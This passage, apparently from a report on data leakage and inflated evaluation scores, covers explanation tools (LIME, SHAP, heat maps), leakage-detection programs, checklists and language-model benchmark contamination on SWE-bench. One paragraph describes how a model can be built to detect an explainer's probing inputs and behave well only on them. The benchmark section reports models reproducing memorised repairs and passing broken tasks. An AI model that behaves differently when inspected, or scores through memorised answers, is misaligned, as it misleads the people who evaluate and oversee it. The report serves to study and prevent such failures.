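Developers can also keep some cases free of the model's influence. The cancer centre could record predictions for some patients without doctors seeing them. The AUC for those patients would stay at 0.62, so the centre would know that the rise to 0.80 came from using the model. But the centre could not tell from the AUC whether using the model was good for patients. To find out, it would have to compare death rates, which would be 30 per 100 among patients whose predictions were hidden and 50 per 100 among the rest.

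Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a randomised version of this comparison as the best test. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors or other carers have access to the model, then compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Randomising doctors rather than patients prevents any doctor from treating some patients with the model and others without it. But the trial needs many doctors, and the group without the model must be beyond its influence. No such group exists for a stock market model that trades on a large scale, because everyone else trades at prices it has helped to set.

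## Do explanations and inspection tools reveal an undeserved high score?

A randomised trial can show whether a model helps people, but it is expensive and takes place only once the model is in use. Looking at how a model handles individual examples, or working out which parts of an input led to a prediction, is cheaper, and either can reveal leaks and shortcuts that a held-out score doesn't show. In experiments, though, people found such faults mainly when the clue the model relied on was easy to see and they had reason to think it shouldn't matter. They often missed or excused faults that were plainly on the screen.

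### Looking at individual examples

In the digit study, participants who loaded their data into Weka could no longer see the images behind the numbers, so they couldn't easily check which digits their model had misread. Patel later built Gestalt, a programming environment that keeps the original data, the features computed from them and the model's answers in one table. If the model has mistaken some triangles for rectangles, the programmer can click on the count of those errors to see the drawings. Some of them may be rectangles mislabelled as triangles.

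To test Gestalt, Patel asked eight computer science graduate students to debug two programs, one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative and one that recognised pen gestures. Each student used Gestalt for one program and a similar environment without its linked displays for the other. Each program contained five planted bugs, and the students had an hour per program. On average, they found 4.25 bugs with Gestalt and 2.88 without it, and fixed 3.75 with it and 2.75 without it. Both differences were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because there were only eight participants.

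Three of the ten bugs would tend to inflate the score. One loaded every positive review twice, so copies of the same review could end up on both sides of the split. Another tested the review classifier on its own training data. The third always tested the gesture classifier on the same person, whose drawings were usually in the training data too. The averages don't show how often participants caught these three. Participants also knew that there were bugs and roughly what accuracy a correct program should reach, while a developer with an inflated score usually knows neither.

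Developers usually have to interrupt their work on a model to study its errors, which discourages them from doing so. *ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) addresses this by showing the model's performance on every example in one interactive display, where developers can open the errors directly.

But examining errors is a poor way to find a shortcut, because a shortcut mostly produces correct answers. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" was right about most posts. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes made on the newsgroup data without noticing how flawed it was. Many researchers had also published classifiers for this task without realising that their classifiers would fail on other data.

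### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, lists the parts of an input that mattered most to one prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. It works with any model that it can ask for predictions. Suppose we want to know why the classifier put a post in the atheism group. LIME does the following:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the post and deletes a random selection of words from each.
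2. It asks the classifier for the probability of atheism for each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original post.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the words still present, using only a handful of words.

The chosen words and their weights are the explanation. For example, the classifier's estimate might be 90% for the full post, 45% without "Posting", 70% without "Host" and 25% without either, while deleting "faith" changes nothing. The linear model would then give "Posting" a weight of 0.45, "Host" 0.20 and "faith" zero. Anyone who reads these weights can see that the classifier is not judging what the post says about religion.

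In mathematical terms, the explanation of a prediction for input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the model that needs explaining, and G is the set of simple models that may serve as explanations. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

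L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over all the altered copies. For each copy, z is the text the model reads, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the original words remain. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With the cosine distance, which the researchers used for text, and σ = 0.25, a copy of a four-word text has a weight of 0.75 if one word is missing and 0.02 if three are.

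Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K words with the Lasso, a method that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. It then calculates the final weights by least squares. For photographs, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

LIME counts close copies more heavily because a complicated model may treat different inputs very differently, and the linear model only has to be accurate near the input being explained. If the complicated model behaves irregularly even there, no short list of weights will describe it well. Some clues also can't appear in the list. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia photographs as "retro" based on the tint of the whole picture rather than any patch.

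"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful on models trained to use at most ten words for any one review, so the words that mattered were known. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them.

### Choosing which explanations to read

Nobody can read an explanation for every prediction, so a companion method, SP-LIME, picks a few that together show as many important words as possible. It starts with a table W with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of word j's weight in the explanation of document i. A word's importance is the square root of its column total. If all the weights are 1, a word that appears in four explanations has an importance of 2, and a word that appears in one has an importance of 1.

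SP-LIME scores a set of explanations by adding up the importance of all the words that appear in at least one of them, counting each word once. It starts with the highest-scoring explanation and keeps adding the one that increases the total most, until it has as many as the user is willing to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with five documents and five words. Word 2 is the most important because it helps explain the most documents. Once SP-LIME has picked document 2, document 3 would add nothing, because the user has already seen words 2 and 3. Document 5 contains only new words, so SP-LIME picks it next. Together, the two explanations cover every word except the first.

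This step-by-step choice is not always the best one, but it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. A shortcut that affects only a few documents has little importance in this sense, so SP-LIME may leave it out.

### Early experiments with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether explanations could identify the better of two models when validation accuracy could not. They added ten meaningless features to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. The researchers then trained random forests until they had pairs that differed by no more than 0.1% in validation accuracy but by at least 5% in test accuracy.

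A simulated user read explanations for both models and marked every meaningless feature in them as untrustworthy. It then chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than the other methods, especially when the user read only a few explanations. But the simulated user recognised every meaningless feature, which is the hard part for a real person.

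Online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts compared two classifiers trained on the newsgroup data. One was the original, and the other was the cleaned version, which had a lower held-out score but did better on web pages. The workers saw six documents, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. There were 100 workers in each of four conditions, which combined two explanation methods with two ways of selecting documents. Workers were good at choosing the cleaned classifier in all four conditions, and best with SP-LIME.

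Other workers improved the original classifier by choosing words for it to ignore. Ten people each marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten new classifiers, and five more for each of the 50 that followed, which produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know about those pages. With SP-LIME, they removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

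#### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier told wolves from huskies by whether the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, and answered the questions again.

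| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but the experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. Asking people again may itself suggest that they missed something. It was also an easy case, since snow is highly visible and everyone knows it has no bearing on whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. Even before the explanations, 17 students didn't trust the classifier. The experiment is good evidence that people recognise an obvious shortcut once an explanation highlights it, but it doesn't show how often explanations would expose a fault in an ordinary model.

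Inspection has also exposed faults that nobody planted. One of Patel's interviewees checked which features most influenced a forum classifier and discovered that it had learned to detect spam. Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious of the cancer microbiome study because a model relied on a virus that infects shrimp. In both cases, somebody knew enough about the subject to see that what the model relied on made no sense. We hear less about inspections that missed a fault, so researchers have to plant faults to find out how often inspection misses them.

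### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added an artificial clue, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

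They tested three types of explanation, but not LIME. Heat maps highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-specified concept, such as stripes. The third method lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the heat maps did highlight it. But the heat maps also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that ignored it, so a developer could try to fix a problem that didn't exist. The heat maps and TCAV did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

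The fault is harder to detect for a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the heat maps of faulty and normal models on such images, and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. Their results support this less clearly, because on the hand X-rays, three of the four heat map methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which the paper classes as weak, so the maps did differ. However, a developer normally has only one model and no fault-free version to compare it with.

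They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
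| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. The other explanations had some effect, as people who saw them gave it a neutral 3 rather than a 4, but a neutral rating may not stop a release. Among people who had the warning, those who saw a heat map rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while those who saw influential training examples gave both models a 3.

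TCAV probably did best because it tests a concept that someone already suspects matters, in this case the tag. It is much less useful against a shortcut nobody has thought of. The newsgroup workers didn't need a warning because LIME showed them the actual words, and anyone can judge whether "Posting" has to do with religion.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, its reader still has to notice it and draw the right conclusion.

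### Faults that people see and accept

Data scientists can see the effect of a leak and rationalize it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average age in the data. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values, but because it affected only high earners, it leaked the answer and made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

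Six participants used a readable model with a separate curve for each feature, the type Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The researchers asked all 11 directly about the relationship between age and income, and only four expressed confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. One of the others said of the peak at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

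The leak was one of six problems in the exercise, and participants noticed between two and three on average. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some admitted that they trusted the tools for being popular or publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they didn't consider it significantly less ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18% rated the model's readiness low and 14% were neutral.

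More experienced people and those who read the charts more accurately gave lower ratings, which suggests that training could help. People who used the readable model interpreted its charts more accurately than SHAP users did and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports another experiment, in which 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a model's guess, and some saw a heat map that supposedly explained it. The guesses always came from the same good model, but the heat maps varied. The genuine ones mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Others came from a faulty model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, and some were random patterns that didn't focus on the face.

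| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Model's guess and genuine heat map | 8.0 |
| Model's guess and faulty model's heat map | 8.5 |
| Model's guess and random heat map | 8.7 |
| Model's guess, presented as coming from an AI called Pat | 8.0 |

In a study by Chu and colleagues, seeing the model's guesses helped participants, but the quality of the heat maps made no significant difference. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as a genuine explanation. The study measured trust by how close participants' guesses were to the model's, and neither type of bad heat map lowered it significantly. Participants rated the random heat maps 4.71 out of 7 on average for being clear and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones.

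This is weaker evidence of blind trust than it seems. The model's guesses were fairly good, and participants could check them against the photographs. One said that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That was sensible, since the bad heat maps had nothing to do with how the model made its guesses. The experiment also can't rule out a moderate loss of trust, because within its margin of error, random heat maps could have moved people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the model's.

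### Explanations that persuade without informing

A developer may also want a model to look better than it is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can deliberately mislead both tools. LIME queries the model with altered inputs, and a post with half its words missing doesn't look much like a real one. A dishonest developer could build a model that detects such inputs and behaves well only on them.

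Accurate information can mislead people as well. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law in the United States. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is lower than that of a model that predicts a pass for everyone (93.7% compared with 94.8%), although 93.7% sounds impressive on its own. The two models differ only in their predictions for Black men, so more of the Black men in the data must have passed than failed.

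Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and decided whether they would pass. Every participant saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model made its decisions.

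Participants who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

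The experiment is small, and it doesn't count against honest explanations, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have exposed the model. A faithful list of the features behind its predictions would have contained only race and gender. Even the pass rate of 94.8% would have helped, because anyone who compared it with the model's 93.7% accuracy could have seen that the model did worse than predicting that everyone passes.

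## Which checks catch leakage before a model is used?

An explanation of a model's predictions exposes a leak only if somebody recognises it, and by then the team has already trained the model. Most checks for leakage can come earlier, and several don't need a model at all. A team would apply them in roughly this order:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List what is known at the moment of prediction | Columns filled in after the outcome | Shortcuts known in time, such as the hospital |
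| Split the data to match the model's use | Familiar people or suppliers in the test set, training on the future | Columns that give away the answer |
| Fit preprocessing on training data only | Test data influencing averages or the choice of columns | Preparation done before the team got the data |
| Search for duplicates and near-duplicates | Copies on both sides of the split | Related records that don't look alike |
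| Test each column alone | One column that predicts too well | A clue spread thinly over many columns |
| Test on data from another place or time | Leaks and shortcuts peculiar to the first source | Faults that both sources share |

### Start with the moment of prediction

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) evaluates a system that shows how the first checks work. The system, SpendSide, is a product of Gupta's own company. It gives each line of an organisation's purchase records a standard commodity code, based on text such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". The code has four levels, from a broad segment down to the exact commodity.

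The system makes its prediction when a new purchase line arrives without a code. At that point it can use the item text, the supplier and the codes the organisation gave to earlier purchases. It can't use the code a reviewer will later choose, or anything calculated from that code, such as a category's total spending. The list of available values should record when each value was entered as well as what it describes, because a column that seems safe from its name may have been updated after the prediction. The list also determines which records belong in training, as the learn-predict separation requires.

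### Four splits of the same purchases

Organisations buy the same things again and again, so their purchase records often repeat the same text. Gupta used public purchase records from two American states, with 343,484 lines from California and 914,683 from Washington. When Gupta split the lines at random, about 61% of the test lines in each dataset had text that also appeared in training. Gupta therefore compared the random split with three others, one that kept all lines with the same text on the same side, one that used earlier periods for training and later ones for testing, and one that held out entire suppliers.

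The table shows accuracy at the most detailed level. The nearest-neighbour model copies the code of the most similar training line, and the transformer is a small language model trained further on this task.

| Data and model | Random | Same text together | Later period | New suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, nearest neighbour | 43.0% | 34.5% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| California, transformer | 43.8% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 32.6% |
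| Washington, nearest neighbour | 87.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| Washington, transformer | 87.1% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 85.8% |

Gupta compared the random split with the same-text split for three simple text models, at four levels of detail, in both datasets. The random split gave the higher score in all 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Nearest neighbour gained the most because it can often find the identical item. The transformer gained 3.4 points in California and 4.1 in Washington. Because the gain varies by model and dataset, readers can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

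The random split also hid a difference between models. In Washington, the transformer scored 2.3 to 3.6 points higher than nearest neighbour on the other three splits, but the two were practically level on the random split. That result alone would suggest that the transformer isn't worth the extra computation.

The right split depends on who will use the system. An existing customer will reorder many items, so a test on later purchases should contain repeats. In California, 51.9% of the lines in that test were repeats, and removing them would make the system look worse than it is for that customer. The supplier split is the better guide for a customer with unfamiliar suppliers.

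### Preprocessing, and programs that read the code

Fitting preprocessing on training data only means using the training rows to calculate averages, choose values for filling gaps and select columns, then applying those results unchanged to the test rows. This matters most for steps that use the labels, since Roth found that scaling, which doesn't use them, made almost no difference when it was fitted on all rows.

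Software libraries offer "pipelines", which bundle the preparation steps with the model and refit them on each training set. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) found a pipeline in only 5.5% of the notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) in its sample. Of the notebooks with a pipeline, 18.1% still had a preprocessing leak, often because the developer had done part of the preparation outside the pipeline.

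Such leaks are hard to see by reading the code. On average, 293 lines separated the step that mixed the data from the step that trained the model. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that finds them by static analysis, which means examining code without running it. Suppose a notebook loads a table of 1,000 patients, picks the 20 most predictive columns, splits the table and trains a model. The program does the following:

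1. It traces where each table came from, so it knows that the training and test tables both derive from the original 1,000 rows.
2. It labels each operation. Converting weights from pounds to kilograms treats each patient separately and is harmless. Picking the best columns combines information from many patients.
3. It finds the commands that train and test a model, and works out which tables each one uses.
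4. It follows the training table backwards. The path leads through the column selection, which used the test patients, so the program gives a warning.

The program also warns when training and test data overlap, or when a notebook has no test data used only once. It can't detect repeated testing that the notebook doesn't record. For example, if a developer edits and reruns the same cell fifty times, the file contains only one test.

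Yang and colleagues tested the program on 100 notebooks that one of them had labelled by hand. It ran on 94 of these and gave 41 warnings, 40 of them correct (97.6% precision). It missed 19 of the 59 known leaks (67.8% recall). The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.9%, which counts each of the three kinds of leak in each notebook separately. A program that never gave a warning would score 79% on this measure. The true recall may be lower than reported, because a second person reviewed only the notebooks where the program and the first person disagreed, so any leak that both missed would not be counted.

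The program flagged possible leakage in 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks from GitHub, including 16.2% of tutorials and 33.0% of course assignments. These figures are a poor guide to how many scores were badly wrong. Scaling was among the most common sources of preprocessing leaks, and accuracy often barely changed when the researchers corrected some of the notebooks.

#### Tracking rows and columns

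*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) describes a more detailed method. For each table, the program records the source file, the columns, the range of rows and whether an earlier step has mixed information between rows. If the training data use rows 1 to 800 and the test data use rows 800 to 1,000, it detects that row 800 is in both. The paper proves that, for a simplified programming language, the method never misses this kind of contamination. The proof doesn't fully cover the working version, which supports only part of Python and relies on a list of known functions.

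On 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions, the program gave 27 warnings, and data scientists at Microsoft confirmed 25 of them, a precision of 93%. With so few warnings, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%. Both false alarms arose because the same command name can refer to a step that mixes rows or to a harmless one. A confirmed leak may also barely affect the score, as in one notebook where a miscounted boundary put a single row on both sides of the split.

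Urban and colleagues did not measure how many leaks their program missed. Its confirmed warnings came from at most 16 notebooks, less than 1% of the total, whereas Yang and colleagues' program reported preprocessing leaks in about 56% of notebooks from two other Kaggle competitions. Yang and colleagues chose competitions that need a lot of preprocessing, which may explain part of the difference, but it is still so large that a team shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as proof of clean data.

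#### Automatic repairs

Two plug-ins bring Yang and colleagues' analysis into code editors. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) works in PyCharm, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works on notebooks in Visual Studio Code. Both highlight suspicious lines and offer a fix, such as splitting the data before selecting columns. The newer one can also pass the problem to a language model.

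Some repairs only mark what the developer still has to do. When a notebook tests several models on the same data, the PyCharm plug-in gives the test data a new name for each use and adds a reminder to load new examples. The newer plug-in inserts a placeholder command for loading a fresh test set. In its published example, the repaired code tests the model on the new data without the column selection that the model needs, so the repair also needs checking.

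Both teams relied on Yang and colleagues' detection figures instead of measuring detection themselves. Eight people tried the first plug-in and three tried the second, and most were satisfied. Nobody tested whether people who use the plug-ins produce more reliable scores.

#### What the code cannot contain

AlOmar and colleagues give an example that no such repair can handle, in which a model predicts people's yearly salary from inputs that include their monthly salary. The code that loads monthly salary looks the same as the code that loads age or education. Likewise, a hospital's program reads the column "antibiotic" with the same command whether doctors prescribed the drug before or after diagnosing pneumonia. Whether the column includes prescriptions made after diagnosis depends on how the hospital keeps its records, so no analysis of the code alone can detect this leakage.

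Yang and colleagues exclude this kind of leak for that reason, along with splits that ignore relations between rows. Urban and colleagues suggest adding an analysis of correlations in the data. This could point to suspicious columns, but good inputs also have strong correlations. Telling the two apart requires someone who knows how the records were created, or a database that stores the time of every entry.

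### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A search for exact copies is simple, but the team has to decide what counts as a copy. Gupta ignored capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces, and also tried nine other definitions. The share of repeated test lines in California stayed between 54.7% and 61.9%, so the problem didn't depend on the definition. However, none of these definitions matches two different descriptions of the same battery.

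Refnd, the splitting program that Lavertu and colleagues tested on peptides, looks for such near-duplicates. It links two records if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which was 50% sequence identity for the peptides. If peptide A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three go on the same side of the split, even if A and C have little in common.

Long chains of links can connect almost the whole dataset, leaving nothing to split. Refnd can then cut the network where there are few links and delete any training record still linked to a test record. For the peptides, this stricter test meant losing about a fifth of the data, with about 8,870 of 11,059 records left on average.

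Comparing every pair of 11,059 peptides takes about 61 million comparisons, and doubling the dataset quadruples that number. Refnd searches only for likely neighbours, which is faster but misses a few. An older program, MMseqs2, left many more similar pairs across the split. Its split lowered the neural network's score, relative to a random split, by only a little over half as much as Refnd's did.

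The lowest score may not be the most accurate estimate. Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of the records the model will be used on and measuring how similar each one is to its nearest training record. The team then chooses the threshold that makes the test records about as similar to their nearest training records as the sampled records are.

### Columns and scores that are too good

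A team can test each column by training a small model on it alone and comparing the score with the full model's. In the INFORMS pneumonia contest, the absence of diagnosis codes by itself predicted the disease almost as well as the winning entry did. The small model should therefore be able to use missing values as a possible signal. It must also be able to handle ranges of values separately, because in the breast cancer contest the risk jumped up and down as patient ID numbers rose.

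A high score is a reason to check where the column came from, but it doesn't prove a leak. The check can also miss a leak that is spread across several columns. The 117 measurements from the breast cancer images together revealed a patient's ID group, though each one may have looked harmless on its own.

Sometimes a team can also calculate the highest score that an honest model could reach. In Gupta's data, buyers often gave the same text different codes. If ten lines say "misc plumbing supplies" and buyers coded six as pipes and four as valves, a model that sees only the text can get at most six right. Adding up the most common code for every text gives the limit:

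(1/N) × Σ over texts t of max over codes c of n(t, c).

N is the number of lines, and n(t, c) is the number of lines with text t that have code c. At the most detailed level, the limit is 79.4% for California and 98.4% for Washington. A reported score of 85% for a text-only model on all the California lines must therefore result from a mistake. But a score below the limit may also be inflated, as the random split's scores were. The formula also sets the limit too high, because it counts every text that occurs only once as perfectly predictable.

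### Tests in another place or at a later time

An outside test can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. In Albzour's leukemia study, most of the overestimate became apparent only when the models were tested on new patients. The outside data have to stay out of development, or they become another validation set. Even a genuine outside test misses a fault present in the data from both places, such as a collapsed-lung detector's reliance on the chest tube.

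Gupta compared the purchase benchmark with the judgement of people using the product. In one month, reviewers at three organisations acted on 1,084 of the model's suggestions and accepted 351 unchanged (32.4%, 95% interval 29.7% to 35.2%). Two text models had scored 31.9% and 34.8% on lines with unfamiliar text in the California data, so Gupta concludes that the benchmark predicted the result.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Both benchmark figures come from the unfamiliar lines within the random split. On the same-text split, which Gupta recommends, the same two models scored 40.8% and 39.7%, well outside the interval. Using the unfamiliar lines is defensible, because the product uses its model only for items it can't match to an earlier purchase. But the organisations also used their own categories, and their acceptance rates differed by about nine points. Gupta, who founded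 the company, points out that no independent party checked these figures and calls them corroboration rather than validation.

The evaluation nevertheless changed the product. The earlier version classified lines by their text alone, and the benchmark showed how little that could achieve. The new version first looks for a match among the lines that the organisation has already coded and in its list of parts, and uses the model only when it finds none. The share of lines with a code rose from about half to between 98.3% and 99.3%. The repeated items that had inflated the test score now help the product find matches. Gupta doesn't report how many of the matched codes are correct. By design, the system now leaves about 12,000 of 920,927 lines without a code because the evidence doesn't show which code is right.

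A company can test a product with a small trial release. Once people act on the product's predictions, the company also needs some cases that the model has not influenced. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their Princeton University preprint that a trial release helps scientists less, because their claim rests on the score itself. Scientists also usually have all the data while they build the model, whereas contest organisers can hold some back.

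Yang and colleagues recommend that, for work under contract, the client should keep the test data and run the finished model on them, so the developers can't learn from the test set even by accident. The evaluator must understand the data well enough to split them properly, and must not repeatedly report scores to the developers. Withholding only the test answers isn't enough, because developers can still combine the test inputs with the training data before preprocessing, as Kaggle contestants often do.

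### Checklists for researchers and reviewers

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed "model info sheets", in which researchers have to argue that their model is free of each type of leakage. A reviewer can then question a specific argument instead of guessing what the code does.

A group of 19 researchers drew up REFORMS, a checklist that covers more than leakage. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, has 32 items in eight parts, from a study's goals to its limits. Three items deal directly with leakage. For these, researchers justify that preprocessing and modelling used only training data, explain how they handled duplicates and related records, and justify every input as legitimate. For other items, they state which population the claim is about, why the data represent it, and what evidence there is that the result holds elsewhere. Strict adherence isn't required, and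 authors and reviewers decide which items are relevant.

Medicine has its own rules for models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what a paper about such a model should report, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether the study's design or analysis is likely to have biased its results. A paper can report everything on the TRIPOD+AI list and still describe a badly designed study.

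There is little direct evidence that such lists reduce errors. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that info sheets would have revealed the leaks in all four civil war papers, but they already knew what the errors were. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* cites research in other fields where reporting standards improved study quality. Better reporting makes errors easier to find, but that doesn't necessarily mean researchers make fewer of them. A stronger test would give the checklist to a random half of a group of research teams and then search every team's code for leaks. The announcement calls a checklist "far from enough" to solve the field's problems.

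The main objection is that the answers depend on the author's understanding. A researcher who doesn't realise that a column was filled in after the outcome will sincerely describe it as legitimate. Even people looking for leaks make mistakes. Yang and colleagues had to correct their own labels for seven of the 100 notebooks.

Factual items are less prone to this problem than items that require a justification. In their guidelines, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of people as well as rows. If a paper reports 10,000 rows from 5,000 patients, a reviewer can ask how the authors split the data, even if they never noticed a problem.

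## Do language models and AI research agents repeat these failures?

A large language model may have no clear split between training and test data. Its developer trains it on a large part of the public web, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called benchmark contamination. It has the same effect as leaving duplicates in both the training and test sets, but outsiders usually can't search for the duplicates because they don't have the training text, so they have to infer contamination from the model's answers.

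### Test questions in the training text

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 and that became a standard measure of progress. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the original repair is public. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

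OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination. GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. When a model's answers seemed to contain detailed information about a task, a second AI system checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given it away. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

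OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, or what the models would have scored without this exposure. One clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For example, one task's hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had added it around that time. If exposure explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the score, about as much as the best published score had risen in six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). But some of the 31 may have been good guesses, and exposure may also have helped with ordinary tasks, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

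The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Most of the flaws were tests that required details missing from the task description. A model that had never seen the repairs would fail most of these tasks, so it would reach only around 84%. A contaminated model could score higher and so appear more skilled.

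OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Of the 731 public tasks, an AI-assisted review found 200 broken and human engineers found 249. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. A model might pass others by guessing the missing details or because it has seen the repair, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how often either happens.

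Benchmark creators can avoid most contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them private, but this is expensive, and outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

### Right once or right every time

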